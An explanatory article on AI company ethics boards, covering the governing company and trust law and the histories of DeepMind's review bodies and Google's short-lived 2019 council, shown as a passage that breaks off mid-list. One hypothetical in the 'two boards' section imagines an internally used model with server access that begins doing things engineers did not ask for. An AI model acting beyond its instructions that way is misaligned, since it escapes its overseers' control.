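# Ethics boards and governance experiments at AI companies

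## What these bodies are and what would let one constrain a company

An AI ethics board is a group of people, inside or outside a company, whose job is to judge whether the company's work on artificial intelligence is acceptable. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the police-equipment maker Axon have all set up something of the kind, under names that range from "committee" to "trust". *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses a wider definition that covers any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. These bodies have very little in common legally, so it helps to sort them by where they sit in relation to the company.

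An internal review committee is made up of employees, who approve project teams' proposals or send them back with comments. Adobe and Sony both have one, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for running AI projects. An outside advisory council, such as Google's short-lived one of 2019, draws its members from universities, campaign groups and other firms, and the company may ignore its advice. Some companies have both, and *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI, gives the software maker SAP as an example. A contract can also oblige a company to follow an outside board's rulings, but the only such board that Schuett and colleagues knew of was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

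A board committee is a small group of the company's own directors to whom the full board has delegated some of its powers. A controlling nonprofit or trust picks some or all of the company's directors. OpenAI has such a nonprofit, and Anthropic has such a trust. An outside assessor tests models or safeguards and reports on them, sometimes while working inside the company, but has no role in governing it.

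Two worries usually lie behind these bodies. One is about a harm that has already happened. OpenAI, for instance, named a council of experts on users' well-being in October 2025, less than two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The other is that a few people will gain great power with nobody to check them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its founders expected AI to become immensely powerful while the companies building it still faced few of the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies.

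### The company law underneath

Most of the relevant law is that of Delaware, the US state where many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company unless the company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors but don't run the business themselves. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director with or without cause.

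The certificate can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. These shareholders can therefore have much more control over the board than their investment alone would give them. Board committees may consist only of directors, so a council of professors who are not directors cannot be one. Its conclusions count if the directors choose to follow them, or if a contract or the certificate includes them.

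Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put other people, or a stated purpose, ahead of themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account of its company law, describes a duty of loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and a duty of care, which means becoming informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. An ordinary board can therefore delay a dangerous product if it thinks the delay will serve the company in the long run. The popular belief that directors must ship such a product or face a lawsuit is mostly wrong. However, these duties do not require the board to delay.

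A public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to shift that somewhat, though it is still a for-profit company with shares and investors. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it is doing, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

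Enforcement is much weaker than the duty. Directors owe no enforceable duty to the public or to affected people as such, and they satisfy the balancing rule with any decision that is informed, disinterested and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would therefore need $2 billion of stock in a private PBC worth $100 billion, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. Being injured by the company's model does not entitle someone to bring this suit, though they may have other claims.

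Delaware's courts first ruled on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, summarises the case. A private PBC needed capital, and two existing investors provided it on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, including the company's public benefit, and it dismissed the claims. The ruling lets a PBC's board turn down money for the sake of its mission. On this evidence, though, PBC status does much less to require such restraint, because the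 ruling gives the same freedom to a board that takes the money, as the directors in this case did.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. Nonprofit control means that a charity appoints and removes the directors of a for-profit company. If the charity's directors neglect its purpose, someone has to take them to court, and the law limits who can. California's list, as reproduced by FindLaw, includes the charity's officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the state's attorney general, but not ordinary members of the public. The attorney general can also authorize someone else to sue.

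The California Supreme Court has resisted making that list any shorter. In California Supreme Court's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, from 1964, a minority of a charity's trustees wanted to sue the majority, and the court rejected the argument that only the attorney general could. In the later California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Victoria* the judges worried that directors facing a suit could end it by voting the plaintiff off the board. (California calls these charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations". They are not PBCs in the Delaware sense, and the two names cause endless confusion.)

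In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a stated purpose. There are no named beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees misbehave, so someone else must be able to enforce the trust. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* recounts a case in which English judges struck down a trust for good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers, partly because nobody could enforce it. Delaware permits purpose trusts and provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or a court appoints. Since the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* of August 2025, the document may expressly give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

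According to the Oregon State Bar's *2019 Or L Ch 162 report and law Stewardship Trusts* (2025), the appeal of holding a business in a trust is that the people who make the decisions do not benefit directly from higher profits. But a founder can create a trust for the good of humanity that nobody acting for humanity can enforce. In Anthropic's case, Morley and colleagues explain, the company and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the trust.

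### Five design choices

Company law leaves most of an ethics board's design open. Schuett and colleagues divide the open questions into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources.

Schuett and colleagues list six possible jobs for a board. It could advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, help with risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. They consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene, because the company can still find a flaw and hold the model back. The other jobs have drawbacks. Advice to directors achieves little if the directors care mainly about profits or prestige. Teams that know a board will check their risk assessments may do them less thoroughly.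 Reviewing risk management takes time and expertise most members won't have.

The choice of legal structure is roughly a trade-off between independence and knowledge. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. It can bind the company, and its members are further from the company's internal incentives, which makes the commitment more believable. For the same reasons, Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to one. Outsiders also take longer to learn what is happening inside the company. Members of an internal board know whom to ask, but they are employees with less protection if they push for something unpopular, and senior management can disband the board at any time.

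Membership matters most at the start. Google put two controversial people on its 2019 council, employees petitioned against them, and the dispute helped end the council. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members, after which the board should choose its own. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and a member's decision on the substance of a case should never count as one. Senior people have more influence with directors, which an advisory board badly needs, but they are hard to recruit and have little time. Axon's former board held two official meetings a year, which is enough to comment on a policy, but a board on that schedule would struggle to examine a model before release.

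Voting rules affect whether a board can act. If the required majority or the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) is too high, the board will tend to do nothing. If it can meet only when the company asks, it will miss emergencies. Whether its decisions are binding matters more. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards are probably more effective, but doubt that many companies would accept one. They also note that even an external board with a contract free of loopholes cannot physically force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a company with enough at stake might choose to pay. A right to elect directors works differently because it changes who gives the orders at the company.

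A board needs money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as the trust that Meta funds several years ahead for its Oversight Board. Reliable information is harder to secure, because management might withhold things, delay them or bury them in long documents, even unintentionally. A board can build its own contacts among the staff, but this takes time, and whistleblowers' reports may make the company look worse than it is. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise cross-checking several sources.

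All this is careful reasoning from a handful of boards, without measurements, and nobody has shown that a company with a well-designed board causes less harm than one without. Schuett and colleagues treat an ethics board as one more layer of defence, whose value depends mostly on who sits on it. They wrote before the most ambitious experiments had become public, and they mention letting an ethics board appoint company directors only in a closing list of possible extensions.

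### Six questions for any such body

Six questions summarize the law and the design choices, and they apply to a committee of employees as well as to a trust.

1. Who appoints and removes its members? If the answer is the executives whose work it judges, a member who causes trouble can expect a short term.
2. What must the company show it? An information right is an entitlement to see documents, systems or staff without asking permission each time. Being sent a briefing does not count.
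3. What can it decide? Plenty of bodies hear about decisions without making them. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined, executives who had decided to deploy a model would share the decision with the company's trust before going ahead. The evaluation scored Anthropic at 75% for having oversight bodies beyond its board of directors, although this step gave the trust notice and no vote.
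4. May it speak publicly? This covers publishing its advice, and also whether a member who resigns can explain why.
5. Who can change its powers or abolish it? A veto that the directors can delete at their next meeting is worth about as much as their patience.
6. Who pays and staffs it? Members with other full-time jobs depend on whoever prepares their papers, and if that is the company's own staff, the company largely sets the agenda.

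The questions interact, and a good answer to one can be nearly worthless without a good answer to another.

### Two boards with the same members

A company could set up two boards with the same seven members. The veto board could block any model release but would see only the summary that management sends. The access board could read any file, question any engineer and run the model, but it could only advise.

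The company's testers asked a new model 100 times for help with producing a dangerous pathogen, and it gave useful help 12 times. Company policy does not require this test, so the company truthfully reports in its summary that the model passed every required test. The veto board sees no sign of a problem and approves the release. The access board finds the 12 cases and takes them to the directors, who may delay the model or release it anyway.

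Now suppose the summary does include the 12 cases, and a competitor is about to launch. The veto board blocks the release, while the access board objects just as strongly but the directors, worried about the competitor, release the model anyway.

Or suppose the danger comes from internal use. Engineers are already using the model, which has access to the company's servers, and it has begun to do things they did not ask for. The veto board has no release to block and probably does not know about the problem. The access board can find out and raise the alarm, but it cannot switch anything off.

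A determined board could do better than this. The veto board could use its veto to get access, by refusing to approve anything until it has seen the raw test results. This works only if its members have some reason to be suspicious and its charter neither treats ten days' silence as consent nor lets the directors overrule it. The access board could publish what it found, or its members could resign and say why, unless they have signed confidentiality agreements. The veto is worth more if the most likely failure is that management goes ahead even though everybody knows the facts, while access is worth more if the most likely failure is that management has not looked for the facts or does not want to disclose them.

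### Ethics washing

Without the right to publish, the access board would be the sort of body that critics have in mind when they talk about ethics washing. Schuett and colleagues use the term for ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations, but it applies easily to boards too. The company announces a panel of distinguished people and gets credit for being overseen, without giving up any decision it cares about. *SCOR* recommends outside advisers partly because they reassure regulators and the public that a company isn't just assessing itself. An adviser whom the company picked, pays and briefs can provide that reassurance without scrutinizing the company much.

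Abiri (2026), a legal scholar, doubts that corporate ethics survive the pressure of quarterly earnings. His paper, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, is a critique of the document Anthropic wrote to shape its model's values. His example is OpenAI, which by his account insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised ads in January 2026. This is one policy at one company, and he is not writing about ethics boards, but a board that can only advise has to work against the same pressure.

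An ethics board's advice can change a decision even if the board has no veto. Schuett and colleagues describe several routes. The board can publish its view and cause an outcry, members can resign or threaten to, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can press the directors. The threat from employees may be the most serious at a company that is short of skilled staff. By DeepMind's own account, its internal review committee played a key role in how the company released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But that release brought the company great prestige, so it was not a demanding test of the committee's independence.

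Public pressure is also an unreliable way to constrain a company. In 2022 nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned over a plan to use taser-equipped drones in schools. Their resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board unable to advise on anything else. At Google, employees directed their pressure at the council itself.

The charge and the reply can both be true of different boards. The way to tell which applies to a given board is to look for a decision that the company changed, to its own disadvantage, after the board objected. Outsiders can do this only if someone publishes the board's advice, because otherwise they can't distinguish a board that stopped many bad ideas from one that stopped none.

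## DeepMind: the promised ethics board, the health review panel and the attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, for $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, a long account of the two companies' relationship. DeepMind's leaders then tried several ways to constrain what they or Google might do with the technology: a secret ethics board, a panel of outsiders for the health business, a new legal structure and an internal review committee. Only the health panel published much about how it worked, so it provides the best evidence in this case.

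### The ethics board of 2014

The sale came with an agreement to set up an ethics board, which neither company confirmed when they announced the deal. The public learned of it through a leak to the technology news site The Information, according to a January 2017 Guardian article. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that the board existed and presented it as one of the ways the company was leading on ethics, but they would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked repeatedly over three years and received only one on-the-record answer.

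The board was meant to keep the technology safe for humanity, according to Nature World News (2016), which was mostly repeating other outlets' reporting. Suleyman said around then that he wanted to make the membership public, but he named nobody. When DeepMind launched a separate research team on AI ethics in October 2017, he described the older board as looking ten to thirty years ahead and concerned with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work (Quartz, *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*).

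That may partly explain the silence, since a board for a technology that did not yet exist would have had few decisions to announce, but it doesn't explain why the names were secret. It also suggests the board had little to do with the products DeepMind was already building, including one that used hospital records.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, points to another possible reason for caution. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about it, quotes a passage about a gathering at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and identifies the event as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board (probably the board promised in the sale). Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests and heard DeepMind's plans. In Mallaby's telling, they then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing a new rival, OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of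 powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, and OpenAI's founding ended that hope.

Musk would no doubt describe the betrayal differently. The reviewer mentions that he reacted strongly to the view of Google's co-founder, Larry Page, that worrying about AI replacing humanity was speciesist. Mallaby also spoke to critics, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* lists extensive interviews with Hassabis first among Mallaby's sources, so the account of the betrayal probably favours Hassabis.

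Still, the episode shows why such a board is hard to recruit for. People who know enough to oversee a leading laboratory, and have enough standing for its owner to listen, may also be able to start a competitor. The experience would have given DeepMind good reason to keep later meetings small and quiet, though nobody has shown that this is why it did so.

### The Royal Free and 1.6 million patients' records

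In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), after clinicians there approached it. The clinicians wanted to detect acute kidney injury earlier. This sudden damage to the kidneys is common among hospital patients and causes few or no symptoms at first. A blood test can reveal it, but hours or days may pass before a busy doctor sees the result. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to possible cases. A standard NHS formula generated the alerts, and the app contained no AI.

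To test the app, the hospital sent DeepMind confidential, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, covering five years. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), which later examined the deal, the transfer took place in October and November 2015 under an agreement between the hospital and Google UK. New Scientist published a critical article in April 2016. In June the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, and to the National Data Guardian, who works to protect health information. In November 2016 the hospital replaced the agreement with a clearer one, this time with DeepMind.

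The Information Commissioner ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Among other shortcomings, the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in a test, according to the press release reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) says that the hospital breached four data protection principles and that the National Data Guardian had found the legal basis "inappropriate" in February.

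The Information Commissioner imposed no fine and let Streams keep using the data while the hospital made the required changes, according to *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman. The hospital signed an undertaking that included establishing a proper legal basis for any future processing (WiredGov, *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019*, 2019).

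This was not a ruling against DeepMind, though some press coverage treated it as one. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides what personal data is for, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's instructions. The Commissioner treated the hospital as the controller, and DeepMind (2017) agreed in its response, adding that it had acted only on the hospital's instructions. This seems legally correct. But it left open whether a Google subsidiary should have accepted five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million people to test an alert, even from a willing hospital, which is a question an ethics board could have asked in 2015.

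### The Independent Review Panel

DeepMind created a health division in February 2016 and announced a panel of outside reviewers at the same time. Science Media Centre says the reviewers were invited in June 2016, but the panel and DeepMind both give February. If the February date is right, DeepMind set up the panel as a precaution before the New Scientist article appeared, rather than in response to it.

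Suleyman chose the nine members himself. He wanted people with expertise and a reputation for integrity who would "yell at us". None had worked with him before. They elected Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament who ran a research forum at a Cambridge college, as chair. They were unpaid and signed a short pledge instead of the usual confidentiality agreement. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had taken some persuading to accept this. The members could set their own agenda and speak to the press whenever they liked, and their one obligation was to publish an annual report.

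DeepMind also gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and had no say over whom it hired. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the excess. Its members saw unredacted contracts and correspondence with the regulators, and the security testers they hired went inside the data centre. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement and urged other companies that handled sensitive data to copy it.

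The panel's rights of access and publication were strong for an advisory body, but its arrangements for appointment and pay were weaker. A founder of the company had picked all the members for one-year terms, a method they called ad hoc. They proposed staggered three-year terms. They also thought that unpaid work on this scale could not continue, and considered asking a foundation to pay them, but questioned why anyone else would want to cover this cost for DeepMind. They eventually favoured a fee from DeepMind, tied to fixed terms and a more independent appointment process.

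#### The 2017 report

The panel published its first report two days after the Information Commissioner's ruling. It had expected the regulators to finish sooner, and had commissioned its own legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. It asked him whether DeepMind was a data controller or a data processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act or patients' confidence, and whether the redactions in the company's published contracts were appropriate. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its agreements or breached confidence.

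The panel therefore treated any remaining problem with the test data as the hospital's responsibility. Its members had called the use of this data the most important question they faced, but they said no more about it because they had no role in reviewing the hospital. They did criticise the original agreement for its lack of clarity. Wainman added that DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data, although he saw no sign that anyone intended to.

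The panel also reported that a security firm, First Base Technologies, had found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. Usability specialists noticed that clinicians could not work the touchscreen in surgical gloves. The panel worried that other hospitals might see Streams as "parachuted in", because it was the Royal Free's staff who had helped to design it. It also told DeepMind to urgently develop a plan for talking to the public, because people would keep suspecting that Google could see their records.

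Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to medical information. The mix of projects may have contributed to the confusion, since Streams used no AI while DeepMind's research on eye scans and radiotherapy did. But the concern is reasonable for any panel of busy, unpaid people, because they can look at everything and still depend on the company to explain it.

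#### What DeepMind changed

DeepMind acted on much of this. It set up an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, and held a day-long meeting at which patients, clinicians and others helped write a set of values for the company. The panel's outside reviewer thought this put DeepMind among the leaders in its field. The Streams team added a warning for lost signal and replaced a yes-or-no button that the specialists had found ambiguous.

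DeepMind answered other points more briefly. It said infection control was a matter for hospitals. The panel also asked what Streams might mean for managers who wanted to measure staff performance. It was worried that hospitals might use the data this way whatever the app was designed for, but DeepMind replied that it had not designed the app for that purpose.

These changes were useful, and most required little sacrifice from DeepMind. The panel's two reports contain no example of DeepMind giving up a product or a source of income because a reviewer objected, though perhaps nothing it was doing by then warranted that.

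#### The 2018 report

In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) tried to anticipate problems by writing 12 principles for DeepMind and any other health technology company. The principles covered matters such as privacy, transparency, reasonable profit and staff who want to raise concerns. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them every year.

The panel also criticized DeepMind for not saying publicly how it expected to make money from health, and warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda if it stayed vague. The panel had seen no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it read clearly restricted what DeepMind could do. BloombergQuint reported the criticism under the headline *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). Such publicity was more or less the only sanction the panel had.

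Alphabet owns both DeepMind and Google, but DeepMind's website promised that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The panel asked what this meant, given that a breast-screening project was about to use Google's cloud storage. It thought the storage was secure, but could see why someone might think DeepMind was already breaking the promise.

The panel also asked whether DeepMind Health could resist an order from Alphabet to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The law would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than it required. The panel recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make those commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

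In DeepMind's friendly reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' robust challenges made the company better. In November 2018, five months after the report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended.

### The attempt at independence

The founders had been trying to get the whole of DeepMind the kind of protection that the panel recommended. They negotiated with Google for years over a more independent structure, but the talks failed. The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks in May 2021, and The Verge Today and Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, both summarise the story. One option was a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google kept a share. Another was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use.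 According to the Journal's sources, the founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. The founders had worried about one corporation having control, but by Singh's account, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

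The founders had little bargaining power. They had sold the company seven years earlier, so they could not outvote the owner. Google was also covering DeepMind's large losses, and The Verge Today's writer assumed that Google badly wanted to earn money from the research. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of funds or a promise that Google would keep funding a company it no longer controlled. The founders and their best researchers could have threatened to leave, which might have worried Google a great deal, but they would have had to start again without DeepMind's computers and code.

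The plan also might not have made the public safer. If the founders had chosen the board of a controlling nonprofit, the laboratory might have answered mainly to them. The case for the plan depends on details the reports don't give, such as who would have appointed the directors.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, as competition from OpenAI's ChatGPT grew. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, is firmly part of Google, from which DeepMind's founders had wanted some independence.

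### The internal review committee and AlphaFold

Meanwhile DeepMind had built up a committee of its own staff, the Institutional Review Committee. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) explain in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that it met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy, according to The Next Web (2023). They discussed changes to research areas and ways to spread the benefits of the technology, and identified projects that needed outside advice.

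A committee like this sees work while it is under way, whereas a panel that reports once a year, like the health panel, will find most of the decisions already made.

The company's main example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The committee helped plan its release. DeepMind wanted to publish a database of AlphaFold's predictions, which biologists could use to study diseases and design drugs. The worry was that someone might also use it to do harm. TIME mentions a drug-discovery company whose researchers found that small changes to their software made it propose toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

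DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in bioethics and security before the release. Hassabis told reporters that the experts thought the benefits would "far outweigh any risks", and that the company had made some adjustments in response. IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* (2022) reports that when an interviewer asked Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, what the company had learned from the Royal Free case, he brought up this outside review.

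If that was the lesson, DeepMind learned half of it. It asked for outside opinions before acting, whereas at the Royal Free the outside scrutiny came after the data had been transferred. But those reporters heard the experts' overall verdict from the chief executive, while the health panel had written and published its own. Outsiders can't tell from that account whether any of the 30 experts objected, or what DeepMind would have done if ten of them had.

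By 2024 a Responsibility and Safety Council was doing similar work at Google DeepMind. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a slide presentation by the company's head of product policy, describes the council as evaluating research, projects and collaborations under Google's AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025.

### Why the panel did not outlast the reorganisation

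The health panel could inspect almost anything in DeepMind's health business and publish its conclusions. It did so for two years, and DeepMind improved its product and its dealings with patients as a result. The panel had no vote on whether the business should move to Google or whether the panel should continue. DeepMind had given its members a pledge and a budget, but neither required Alphabet to keep the panel if the health team moved elsewhere in the group.

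DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British unit and that the structure was unlikely to suit a global one. This has some merit, because the reviewers knew the NHS well and Google would have needed different people to judge a product for hospitals in other countries. But a bigger business with more patients' data is a reason to enlarge or replace a panel, and the explanation does not justify ending it without a replacement.

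The hospitals' contracts still gave patients some protection by limiting what anyone could do with their records, and the Information Commissioner could still investigate. But patients lost a group of outsiders with a standing right to come in and check the promises that went beyond the law, just as Google took over the team that had made those promises.

The hospitals were probably the only parties who could have prevented this without Google's agreement. They had something DeepMind wanted, so they could have insisted on contracts that required the panel to continue.

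## Google's outside council and the internal review committees at Google and Microsoft

While the health panel was working in London, Google's staff were arguing over a Pentagon contract. Google responded with written principles, an internal review process and a very short-lived outside council. Microsoft already had its own committee by then.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in military drone video. Google joined it in 2017, and the technology site Gizmodo revealed its involvement in March 2018. Google described the work as non-offensive, but Kowitt (2019) points out in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* that better analysis of drone images could also make drone strikes more accurate.

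In April thousands of employees signed a petition calling on Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). At the start of June Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles. The protest probably determined when the principles appeared and what they ruled out, though Google had been putting together policies on such questions for years, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

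The principles set out general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then listed applications that Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technology built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The list also included technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google could still build it if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons entry had no such exception.

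Pichai also said that Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles might not have forbidden Maven, since Google could have argued that the main purpose of labelling objects in a video is not to injure anyone.

That October Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Without those certifications it might well have lost the bid anyway, so it is hard to tell how much Google gave up for the principles.

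### The council that never met

Nine months after publishing the principles, Google tried to add outside scrutiny. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Its eight members would meet four times that year to consider hard cases under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker (2019) also promised in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* to publish a report summarising the discussions.

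The council could not veto anything. Walker told a conference in San Francisco that it would have no set agenda but that its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

Five of the members were academics: the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Alessandro Acquisti, who studied the economics of privacy. William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, ran a foreign policy think tank. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company called Trumbull. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

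People objected to Gibbens and James almost immediately. Gibbens's company worked in defence, and Google (2019) noted in her biography that she had once managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone. She was a strange choice to anyone who had opposed Maven the previous spring. James had opposed the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, and her foundation was known for casting doubt on climate change.

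Acquisti declined his seat within days, writing only that he did not believe "this is the right forum". On 1 April a group of employees published a letter asking Google to remove James. They argued that the harms of AI fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable communities should be central to decisions about it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* reproduces that passage. Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed, and the organisers counted more than 300 supporters outside the company, according to Common Dreams (2019).

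A second petition opposed Gibbens, one of three women on the council along with James and Bryson. When someone asked Bryson whether she was comfortable serving with James, she replied that she knew worse about one of the other members, which did not help the council. Piper quotes the remark in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*.

Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to the original announcement, Google said the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. The company said it would start over and find other ways to get outside opinions.

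### Why the council failed

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James wrote that Google had given in to "the mentality of a rage mob". Employees had called her a bigot, although she was a Black woman who had helped integrate a white school in Virginia at the age of 12. She had hoped to test her thinking against that of people who disagreed with her, and she thought that a company with so much control over what people read should listen to conservatives.

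This last argument is reasonable, since a council drawn entirely from one side of American politics would have had its own credibility problem. But it only supports including a conservative, and the employees objected to this particular one. They argued that she had opposed legal protection for a group that AI systems might treat badly, which is relevant to a council on fairness in machine learning.

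Other people thought the council had deeper problems than James's appointment. For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group, complained that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a legal council with one lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to pay affected communities to review its products. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needs the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products.

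Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, distinguished two jobs that companies call "ethics". He thought companies were happy to do the daily work of finding and reducing harms, for example by running a tool that detects bias, but terrified of judging whether a whole line of products should exist.

In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Bryson disagreed with most of the critics. She pointed out that Google had never meant the council to have executive control and had never called it an ethics board. Google wanted outspoken people who knew things its own staff did not. The council was going to spend its whole first meeting attacking a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. After the cancellation, Google presumably still had the policy, but nobody from outside had tested it. She thought the public would be less safe as a result, including the groups on whose behalf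 critics had attacked the council.

Bryson is right that a day of hostile questions from informed outsiders can improve a policy. The DeepMind health panel had improved an app in much the same way. But the panel's members had a budget and saw the contracts, whereas Google promised its council only meetings and a summary report.

The council collapsed in April 2019 because of the members Google chose, and its lack of power helps explain why a dispute over two of them was enough to end it. An advisory council has little to offer except its members' credibility, so this one was worth little to Google once thousands of employees had rejected two of them. A body that could block products would still have mattered. Google could have replaced James or explained how it had chosen her, but it lost nothing by closing the council instead, since no contract or rule required it to have one.

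### How Google's internal review worked

The council's end did not affect the internal review Google had set up to apply the principles. In a December 2018 progress update, Walker described three levels of review.

1. A product team, researcher or salesperson brings a proposal to a "responsible innovation" team, which handles daily operations and makes the first assessment. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers.
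2. The reviewers consider the best and worst things that could happen, and estimate the scale, severity and likelihood of each. They can call on senior experts from across the company who know the technology or the market.
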